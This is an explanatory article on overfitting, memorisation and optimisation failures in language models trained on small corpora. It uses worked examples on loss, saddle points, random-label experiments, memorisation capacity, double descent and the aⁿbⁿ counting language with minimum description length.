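# Overfitting and poor optima in language models trained on small corpora

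## What overfitting, memorisation and a poor optimum are

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Almost all current models learn by predicting what comes next in passages from a collection of writing, called a corpus. When the corpus is small, the model may learn to predict the training text almost perfectly but new text badly, which is called overfitting. Training may also stall, so that the model predicts even its training text badly. Practitioners sometimes describe either problem as being "stuck in a local optimum", which is unfortunate because the remedy for one tends to worsen the other.

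Researchers study small corpora partly because children learn language from so little data, and partly because good human writing may run short. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives both reasons for studying models when text, but not computing power, is scarce.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the opening words of "So long and thanks for all the fish" as its running example. After "So long and thanks for", a model with the textbook's toy vocabulary of four words gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.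 The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, "all", so it is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. The loss would be 0 if the model had given "all" a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability approaches 0.

After "all", the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The loss on a text of T tokens is the average over positions:

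L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss for these two positions is 0.54 nats, since the logarithm is natural. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts this to 0.78 bits. Raising e to the loss gives a perplexity of 1.72, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 1.72 equally likely tokens.

Before training, the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, are set to small random values. They cannot all start at zero, because the units in the hidden layers would then output zero and receive no signal to change, according to the lecture slides of Cal CS 288 (2020), a Berkeley course. With random values, the network gives every token nearly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens the loss on any sentence starts near ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language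 Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how these probabilities change during training in Pythia, a public family of models. They stayed near uniform for about 16 training steps. By step 256 they matched word frequencies, so "the" was likely everywhere, and they began to depend on the context only after that.

Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent. Each step calculates how the loss on a small batch of text would change if each parameter rose slightly, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the slopes and η is the step size, or learning rate. In the example, each word's probability comes from a raw score, and the slope for that score is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is the right one. The slope is therefore −0.56 for "all" and +0.33 for "the". If training could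 adjust the four scores directly, one step with η = 1 would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64. A real network can change the scores only through millions of parameters that it also uses for every other sentence, so a step that improves this prediction also changes others, for better or worse.

An epoch is one full pass through the corpus. Training on a small corpus usually takes many epochs, and the number of unique tokens counts the corpus once, however many epochs the run lasts. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the data.

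### Two ways to end badly

Researchers measure a model's loss on the text it trains on (training loss) and on text held back from training (validation loss). Overfitting means that validation loss rises, or stops falling, while training loss continues to fall.

*Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) contains a clear example of overfitting during fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned language. The fine-tuning adjusted 11.5 million parameters using a few hundred competition mathematics problems. The validation loss reached its lowest point, 0.374, at step 200, when the training loss was 0.210. By step 1,000 the training loss had fallen to 0.004, but the validation loss had more than doubled to 0.826. The paper's explanation is that the model had begun to copy exact token sequences from the training problems,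 which is plausible, but the loss curves alone cannot establish it.

Copying of that kind is memorisation, which means storing particular training examples instead of a regularity that covers unseen ones. A network that has stored "So long and thanks for all the fish" will put nearly all its probability on "fish" after "thanks for all the", which doesn't help it predict "Goodbye, and thanks for all the help". An abstraction would help, meaning a regularity stated over categories, rules or structures (a noun can follow "the"). Memorisation and overfitting often occur together, but they are different. A model can store a famous sentence word for word while its validation loss keeps improving, because overfitting concerns the average over held-out text.

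A model can become more useful even as its validation loss rises. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), an autoregressive model with a billion parameters made 64 passes over 1.5 billion unique tokens, and its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving after validation loss began to rise. Scores on these tests depend only on whether the right option gets a lower loss than the wrong ones, and the gap between those losses was still widening.

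In an optimisation failure, training ends with a high training loss although the same network could reach a lower one. A high loss alone doesn't show this, because the network may be too small or the text too unpredictable. Retraining the network with only the seed changed can show that a lower loss was possible. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained one 12-layer network eight times on web text. Five runs ended with validation perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three with 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Each run made a single pass through roughly nine billion tokens, which leaves little opportunity to overfit, so the three worse runs almost certainly fitted their training text badly too.

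In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that their 56-layer image classifier ended with a higher training error than their 20-layer one. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 trained layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but training did not find it. They added shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes it easy for the block to pass its input through unchanged. On a larger image collection, a 34-layer network without shortcuts had a higher error than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error (25.0% against 27.9%).

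A small data set can cause optimisation to fail. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports ten failed runs on a small data set in which the training loss stayed close to its starting value. The paper traces the instability to the practice of fixing the number of epochs, which gives very few training steps when there is little data. Someone who saw only the poor test scores and knew that the data set was small might well have diagnosed overfitting and shortened training further.

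An overfitted solution is the end state of overfitting, a setting of the parameters with low training loss and high validation loss. The table compares it with an optimisation failure for an imaginary network with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The figures are invented, except for the starting loss.

| State of the network | Training loss (nats) | Validation loss (nats) | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
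| Before training | 9.01 | 9.01 | Training |
| Optimisation failure | 5.90 | 5.92 | Another seed or learning rate, more steps |
| Good solution | 2.60 | 2.75 | |
| Overfitted solution | 0.40 | 4.80 | Fewer epochs, regularisation, more text |

Validation loss alone is high in both bad cases. Only the training loss tells them apart.

### Minima and saddle points

The term "poor optimum" comes from picturing the loss as a landscape over all possible parameter settings. A local minimum is lower than every point near it, and the global minimum is the lowest point anywhere. A saddle point is flat but neither a minimum nor a maximum. For example, x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, which is the lowest point along the x-axis and the highest along the y-axis.

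The online textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* uses the curve f(x) = x cos(πx), between −1 and 2, to illustrate minima. The curve has a local minimum near x = −0.27, where f is −0.18, and its global minimum near x = 1.09, where f is −1.05. Gradient descent with small steps moves downhill from its starting point. If it starts at x = 0, it moves left to the local minimum and stays there, while from x = 0.5 it reaches the global minimum.

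Real networks have millions of dimensions, so the picture is somewhat misleading. A flat point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upward in every direction, so a flat point is more likely to be a saddle point. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) used a model from the physics of magnets to argue that bad local minima are a problem for small networks but rapidly become rarer as networks grow. They acknowledged that some of their assumptions may be unrealistic. Even so, a high training loss does not show that a run is in a local minimum. The run may be near a saddle point, or its loss may just be falling very slowly, which He and colleagues suspected was happening in their deep networks.

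The model with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest validation loss, because training can only lower the loss on the text it has. The textbook chapter illustrates this by adding a ripple, 0.2 cos(5πx), to the same curve to represent the random variation in a finite sample. The rippled curve has its global minimum near x = 1.02, to the left of the true one, so perfect optimisation would slightly miss the true minimum. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that the global minimum of a large network's training loss is not worth looking for, since it often overfits.

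### Networks and regularisers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions, so the prediction after "all the" can depend directly on "thanks". The older recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size state, which must hold any information from earlier tokens that later predictions will use. The LSTM, the best-known recurrent network, has gates that control what the state retains. These designs differ in inductive bias, the tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others that fit the data equally well.

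Regularisation is any change to training meant to lower validation loss, even if the model fits the training data less closely. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every parameter towards zero at each step. A parameter stays large only if the data repeatedly push it away from zero, and a pattern found across the corpus does this more reliably than an oddity of one sentence.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, perhaps one in ten, and the network uses all of them afterwards. This makes it harder for the network to reproduce a training example through one exact combination of units.

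Early stopping ends training once validation loss no longer improves. On the mathematics problems it would have halted near step 200. The moment can come very soon: in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025), validation loss on the Penn Treebank, a newspaper corpus of about a million words, bottomed out around epoch 2 of a planned 8, although dropout was already in use. (An epoch there covered only about 80,000 positions in the text.)

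### How small is small

A million tokens is about as much text as seven or eight novels. A child's input is on the order of 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition to train models on no more than about that much text, reports that children need fewer words than that and that large models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more. Gülbahar and colleagues count about 13 million tokens for every 10 million words, so 100 million words is about 130 million tokens. Dolma, a public training corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, has three trillion tokens, about 23,000 times as many. The comparison with children is loose, since they hear words in a setting and a model gets only the text.

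### Why a larger model might overfit more

The usual explanation is the bias-variance trade-off. Training the same kind of network many times, each time on a fresh small corpus from the same source, would produce varying predictions. Bias is the error in the average of these predictions, and variance is their scatter around that average. For squared error, the expected error on new data is exactly the bias squared, plus the variance, plus the noise in the data. Cross-entropy does not divide as neatly, but the same idea applies.

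A small network has high bias because it can express little of the pattern in the data, and low variance because it can fit few of the corpus's chance features. A large network has more capacity, meaning that its parameters can store more information. If "thanks for all the" occurs once in the corpus, followed by "fish", a large network can learn to predict "fish" with near certainty. Trained on a corpus where "help" followed the phrase instead, it would predict "help" just as confidently. On this account, validation loss follows a U-shaped curve as networks grow, first falling with the bias and then rising with the variance. Gülbahar and colleagues therefore treat model size as a form of regularisation.

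Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) report this pattern in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*. They trained three transformers for 20 epochs on 150 million tokens. Validation loss was 2.82 nats with 125 million parameters, 2.66 with 350 million and 2.72 with 1.3 billion, although the largest model had the lowest training loss, 1.86. The evidence is thin because there are only three models, their learning rates differed, and validation loss rose by only 0.06 nats from the middle model to the largest.

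The trade-off is also an incomplete theory. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that test error can fall a second time once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, a pattern they named double descent. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured image classifiers and found that variance rose and then fell as the networks got wider, which suggests why test error falls again.

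"Overfits more" is also ambiguous. It may mean that validation loss starts rising sooner or that its minimum is higher. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), models were trained on a repeated pool of 100 million tokens mixed into other text. In every language and domain tried, the larger models began to overfit earlier but reached a lower minimum loss, so they would have done better with early stopping.

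## Random labels and random strings

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks can memorise their training data. They used CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and then trained ordinary image classifiers. Because no rule connects the pictures to these labels, a network can get the training examples right only by memorising them.

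A small version of the Inception image classifier, with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on randomly labelled training images but only 9.78% on test images, which is about chance for ten categories. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor and required no change to the learning rate. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

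When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can evidently learn a general pattern and memorise exceptions to it in the same training run.

They also proved that a very simple network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples with d input numbers each. The network uses d parameters to reduce each example to a single number. Each example also has its own unit, with a threshold just below the example's number, so the unit outputs zero for every example with a smaller number. If the units' weights are set in increasing order of these numbers, each weight can correct the error on its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR10 this takes about 102,000 parameters, and the small Inception network had 16 times as many.

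### What the experiment implies about real data

A common explanation for good test performance had been that a network's design or regularisation restricts it to simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why random labels undermine this. A network restricted to simple functions should have similar training and test error. Test error on random labels is inevitably high, so training error should have been high too, but it was almost zero.

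Regularisation does not fully explain why these networks generalise. Even with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted 91.2% of the random labels. Without any regularisation, its test accuracy on the true labels fell from 77.8% to 59.8%, still about 600 times better than chance. The one exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay.

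According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the random-label result shows that bounds based on architecture alone are too weak, and that an explanation of generalisation must also involve the data or the training procedure. The result does not show that networks memorise real data. In a language model the next token serves as the label, so a training loss near zero is no evidence that the model has learned any grammar.

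### Why large networks rarely stall

Training was nearly as easy on random labels as on true ones, so whatever lets a network reach a low training loss cannot be what makes it generalise. The usual explanation for the low training loss concerns the flat points of the loss landscape. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) builds on results from statistical physics about random functions of many variables. If such a function were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others, about one in 10³⁰ flat points in 100 dimensions would be a minimum.

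The directions are not really independent. The higher the loss at a flat point, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it. Flat points with a high loss are therefore almost always saddle points, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

To see whether networks behave like these random functions, Dauphin and colleagues searched for flat points in the loss of a small network trained on shrunken images. They used Newton's method, which can converge to saddle points as well as minima. The share of downhill directions did rise with the error. They also found that the loss was nearly level in many directions, which makes a saddle point slow to leave. If the downhill direction has a curvature of −0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by 1.0001, and getting a thousand times further away takes about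 69,000 steps. On a plot of the training loss, this slow escape would look like a local minimum.

The argument by Choromanska and colleagues that bad minima become rarer as networks grow has a similar origin, but they derived it from the structure of a deep network. The network's output is a sum over every path from an input to the output, and each path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it. To turn this sum into the physicists' model of a magnet, they had to assume that the inputs on different paths are independent. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, each input feeds 10,000 paths, and the theory treats it as 10,000 unrelated random numbers. They also assumed that an input does not affect which paths are active, although this effect lets a real network compute more than a weighted sum.

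Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call these "very strong assumptions". But Choromanska and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of real networks, so the conclusion may well be more reliable than the derivation.

In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) studied linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. He proved that with a squared loss, every local minimum of such a network's loss is a global minimum, and every other flat point is a saddle point. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, applied one after the other, and should output 1 when its input is 1. Its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. The only other flat point is the saddle at a = b = 0.

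With a third weight, the loss becomes (abc − 1)², which has no curvature in any direction at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, since raising all three weights together lowers the loss, but a method that relies on downward curvature to escape saddles would fail there. Kawaguchi proved that deeper linear networks have "bad" saddle points of this kind.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result on minima to any convex, differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, provided that the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. But a linear network can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, and for nonlinear networks Kawaguchi had to adopt the independence assumption.

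Without that assumption the claim is false in general. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) contains a counterexample built from rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In the bad minimum, every unit is off for at least half of the examples, so a small change in the weights has no effect on those examples. The network already classifies the others with enough margin that they add nothing to the loss. The slope is therefore zero and training stops, even though a straight line could separate the two classes. The paper also describes a task on which a small enough network very probably ends in a local minimum, while a large enough one very probably reaches a global minimum, which fits the claim that size helps.

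The theory describes where minima lie but doesn't guarantee that training will reach a good one in a reasonable time. The large 56-layer classifier that He and colleagues trained still ended with a higher training error than a shallower one.

### A perfect fit that predicts badly

Zhang and colleagues had shown that a network can fit true labels and random labels equally well, but those were different tasks. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) asked whether two networks that both fit the same true labels perfectly could perform very differently on new images.

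Researchers made altered copies of each training image, with some pixels blanked out, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then used the resulting parameters as the starting point for ordinary training on the true labels. ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR10 both from this starting point and from the usual random initialisation. Its test accuracy was 56.0% when it started from the memorised labels and 84.8% when it started from random initialisation. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, so optimisation had not failed in either case.

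The parameters hardly moved in the second stage. Training from the memorising start moved them a distance of 0.21 relative to the size of the final parameters, compared with 0.95 for training from a random start. The second stage apparently changed the memorised solution just enough to fit the true labels.

Liu and colleagues then added three standard techniques, including augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images, and momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next.

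| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

In their interpretation, regularisation makes complicated solutions look worse long before training has fitted the data, which steers training away from them. That is plausible for weight decay and augmentation, but it fits the momentum result less well, because momentum adds no penalty for complexity and still closed nearly the whole gap on its own. Plain gradient descent may have moved too little to leave the neighbourhood where it started.

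The experiment shows that bad global minima exist and that training can end in one, but it needed a deliberately harmful starting point. From a random start, even plain gradient descent found a fairly good solution. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training networks on random labels first sometimes helped and sometimes hurt further training on different images. The paper attributes the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

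### Measuring memory in bits

Training on random labels shows that a network can memorise, but CIFAR10 was too small to show how much. A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, so the 50,000 labels carried 166,000 bits in total, only a tenth of a bit per parameter of the small Inception network.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the limit on memorization in language models by training transformers on random strings, whose tokens are drawn independently and with equal probability. One string doesn't help to predict another, so any improvement over uniform guessing must come from memorization.

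*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) later repeated the measurement with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, so specifying a string takes 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, specifying the string with the model's help takes only one bit per token, or 64 bits in all, and the model has stored the other 640.

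The total number of bits stored over the training set rises with the number of strings, then levels off at the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.64 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but measured capacity only on models with up to about 20 million.

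Real text is harder, because a model can predict a sentence well by having stored it or by knowing the language. Morris and colleagues call the stored part unintended memorisation, and define it as

unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

Here X is the training text, Θ is the process that generates such text, Θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the number of bits needed to specify X given whatever follows the bar. The true process is unknown, so in practice a second language model trained on much more text replaces it. Suppose encoding a passage takes 704 bits under uniform guessing, 300 under the second model and 220 under the trained one. The trained model has 80 bits of unintended memorisation about the passage, which is the drop from 300 to 220. The drop from 704 to 300 counts as generalisation because it comes from knowing the language.

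On real text, unintended memorisation grew with the size of the training set until the model reached its capacity. With more text than that, unintended memorisation fell and the model began to generalise. A likely reason is that a full model can lower its loss further by using its limited capacity for shared patterns instead of individual sentences. A pattern found in thousands of sentences lowers the loss on all of them, while storing one sentence takes a similar number of bits and lowers the loss only on that sentence.

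### How firm is 3.6 bits?

The 2026 version of *How much can language models memorize?* keeps the estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and Tan and colleagues got a similar result. They retrained all 2.2 million parameters of a model and measured 3.95 bits per parameter. The measurement depended heavily on how long they trained. It was 3.04 after 16,000 steps and 3.62 after 64,000, and it was still rising slowly at 256,000. Any such figure is therefore a lower bound on the network's capacity.

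Other kinds of data give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) puts the capacity for facts, such as a country's capital, at 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to learn one random answer per input. They also found that models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples could still learn an arithmetic rule without memorising them first.

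Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, criticise the earlier work for tuning its training too little. They also note that with a fixed number of training steps, as in Morris and colleagues' experiments, a larger dataset gets fewer passes, which could make a model appear to reach its capacity before it has. In their own experiments on random facts, where each fact could appear up to 40,000 times, the width a transformer needed grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, far more slowly than earlier estimates suggested.

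This result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every item in the vocabulary. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, totalling about 700,000 bits, and the smallest network that learned it had 4,617 parameters outside the table and roughly 316,000 inside it. Counting all parameters, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, which is close to the figure from Allen-Zhu and Li and so does not refute it. Most of these estimates for well-trained language models fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

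### Double descent

Morris and colleagues also tracked the loss on held-out text. It was highest when the information in the training set roughly matched the model's capacity, and it fell again as the training set grew. Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern, called double descent, when they increased the size of the model instead. In both cases the peak lies where the model can only just fit its training data.

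A small calculation shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the right answer is always 1, and there are two training examples, one correctly recorded as 1 and the other wrongly as 1.5. A model with one parameter can only predict a constant, so it predicts the average, 1.25, and has an error of 0.25 on a new example.

The model now gets a second parameter, which multiplies an irrelevant measurement. The measurement is 0 in the first training example, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the new example. The only setting that fits both training examples exactly multiplies the measurement by 5. The prediction for the new example is then 1 + 5 = 6, an error of 5.

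A third parameter multiplies a measurement that is 1 in the second training example and 0 in the other two. There are now infinitely many exact fits. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest parameters. Here that fit puts nearly all of the mistake on the third parameter, and the new prediction is 1.05. The model has memorised the mistake where it does little harm. (The example is rigged, of course, since the third measurement happens to be zero in the new example.)

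A model with just enough parameters to fit the data can fit the noise in only one way. More parameters let it store the noise harmlessly, and more data keep it from fitting the noise exactly. A related peak in the loss can appear when training repeats only part of a corpus.

Large language models are normally trained on far more data than they could memorize. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters could store 36 billion bits, less than 1% of the information in a corpus the size of Dolma. Training on a small corpus moves a model closer to the peak.

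### A rough comparison for a small corpus

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters would have a capacity of 1.08 billion bits. Researchers have used a corpus of 200 million tokens to study training with unlimited compute. If each token carries 3.75 nats, that corpus holds 750 million nats, which is also 1.08 billion bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). By this estimate, the model is just large enough to store the whole corpus.

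The match is partly a coincidence of the numbers chosen. The 3.75 nats is a loss, which depends on the predicting model. Under a better model with a loss of 3.2 nats, the same corpus would hold only 0.92 billion bits. The capacity estimate is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from models at most about a fifteenth of the size. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 600 million bits, a little over half of the corpus as measured at 3.75 nats.

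A model cannot use all of its parameters to store random data, because they also have to hold what it knows about the language. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge and regularisation leave a capacity for random facts orders of magnitude below the raw parameter count. The argument is theoretical, and the gap may be smaller for a model that sees the same small corpus hundreds of times. Storage also depends on which layers the parameters modify. Tan and colleagues attached small sets of extra trainable weights to different layers of a frozen model, and sets of about the same size stored between 2.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter.

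A model can overfit before it reaches its storage capacity. Storing a tenth of the corpus, 108 million bits, would lower the average training loss by 0.375 nats without changing the validation loss. That is already a large gap, and a model with far fewer than 300 million parameters could store that many bits.

Memorization also fades with further training. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on web text without repetition. Its advantage on passages it had already seen mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. A model trained repeatedly on a corpus of 200 million tokens sees every passage again long before that.

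## A counting language whose correct solution training moves away from

A network can predict random strings only by memorising them. Researchers have also studied the opposite case, in which one short rule generates all the text and they can write down a network that predicts it perfectly. A favourite example is the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by equally many b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. (Such artificial languages also serve as pretraining material for models that later learn natural text.)

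To produce a training set, a program draws n at random for each string, with probability P(n) = 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹. About 30% of strings are ab, 21% are aabb, and long strings are rare but possible. Each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 or by a b with probability 0.3. The first b is always followed by n − 1 more b's and then an end marker, so a network has to count the a's to predict the end marker.

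### Counting with one hidden unit

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a recurrent network that does this with a single hidden unit. The unit goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b. Three output units give each possible next symbol a raw score. The network replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their sum to get probabilities. On the string aabb it works like this:

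| Symbol just read | Counter | Score for a | Score for b | Score for end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

The end marker always has the same tiny score, which has almost no effect on the probabilities until the counter returns to zero after the last b. Then no other score is positive, so the end marker gets a probability of 1. None of this depends on n, so the network is correct to within one part in a million for every string in the language.

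In *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues analysed a one-unit network that reads brackets. Its state h becomes max(0, s + Uh) at each step, where s has one value for an opening bracket and another for a closing one. They proved that the network counts correctly only if U is exactly 1 and the two values of s are equal and opposite, with the opening one positive. If U were 0.99 and each opening bracket added 1, the count could never exceed 100.

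### One correct LSTM and 3,360 trained ones

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed that an LSTM can count without limit, while the GRU, a similar network with a different arrangement of gates, cannot. Lan, Chemla and Katzir followed Weiss et al.'s recipe to build a "golden" LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024). One of its three memory cells holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. At every step a gate multiplies this memory by a number between 0 and 1, so the count survives only if the gate's output is 1. They set the gate's bias to 127, large enough that the computer rounds the output to 1. The golden network made no errors on test strings up to n = 1,500, and its construction works for any n. *Exploring the Long-Term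 Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) found that trained LSTMs rarely push their gates this far.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. They varied the number of strings, the seed, the type of random start, dropout and early stopping, and used either the plain loss or the loss with L1 or L2 regularisation. L1 adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. L2 adds the sum of their squares, which has much the same effect as weight decay.

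The trained network with the lowest validation loss was trained with early stopping but no dropout, L1 or L2. It was correct up to n = 72, although the longest string in its training set had n = 21. At n = 73 it began to predict the end marker one b too early. On test strings up to n = 1,500, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right. The validation strings stopped at n = 71, so validation loss could not have exposed this failure.

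Lan, Chemla and Katzir compared the trained networks' losses with the golden network's to find out whether training had missed the correct solution only by chance. The table gives the lowest training loss found in the neighbourhood of each network, with the L1 and L2 penalties multiplied by 0.1.

| Objective | Golden network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
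| Plain loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Loss + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |

The network trained without early stopping got only 65% of the predictable test symbols right, yet its plain loss was slightly lower than the correct network's. With L1 or L2 added, there were points close to the correct network with lower loss and worse test accuracy. The correct network is therefore not a minimum of the plain, L1 or L2 objective, and better optimisation would not lead to it. Early stopping and dropout alter where training ends up rather than the objective, and here the selected network was still not an exact counter.

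The L1 and L2 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Sixteen of the golden network's weights have an absolute value of 127 or 254, and their squares add up to about 403,000. Multiplied by 0.1, that sum adds a penalty of about 40,000 to a prediction loss of 0.36. Weights of 20 would have held the gates at 0.999999998 with about a fortieth of the L2 penalty. Comparing the prediction loss alone is fairer, and that difference is tiny.

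### Why a wrong answer has the lower training loss

Suppose the training set is ab, ab and aabb, so n is 1, 1 and 2. The true distribution gives ab a probability of 0.3 and aabb a probability of 0.21, for a training loss of (1.20 + 1.20 + 1.56)/3 = 1.32 nats per string. A network that copies the sample frequencies gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which lowers the training loss to (0.41 + 0.41 + 1.10)/3 = 0.64 nats. Minimising the training loss therefore moves the network away from the true distribution. But the copying network gives every string with n of 3 or more a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on the 49% of new strings that are this long.

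A larger sample narrows the gap but does not close it, because sample frequencies almost never match the true probabilities exactly, and every sample has a longest string.

However, a network could move away from the true distribution and still count perfectly if it changed only the probability that the a's stop. For these three strings the best value is 0.75 instead of 0.3, which lowers the training loss from 1.32 to 0.75 nats. This network would predict the lengths of new strings badly, but it would still match every a with a b. Any method that estimates a probability from three examples risks the same error. The trained LSTM failed more seriously because its count was inexact.

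### Charging for the network

The remedy that Lan, Chemla and Katzir propose is to change the objective to minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard definition:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The second term is the ordinary training loss, summed over the whole training set and converted to bits. The first term is an addition to that loss, and it penalizes the network for any detail of the sample that it stores.

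They count the bits by writing each weight as a fraction and encoding its sign, numerator and denominator. The weights 2/5 and 1/10 take 13 bits each, while 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000, takes 57. L1 and L2 would penalise 0.02234 less than 1/10 because it is smaller. A network could therefore store a lot of memorised information in the later digits of small weights without L1 or L2 penalising it.

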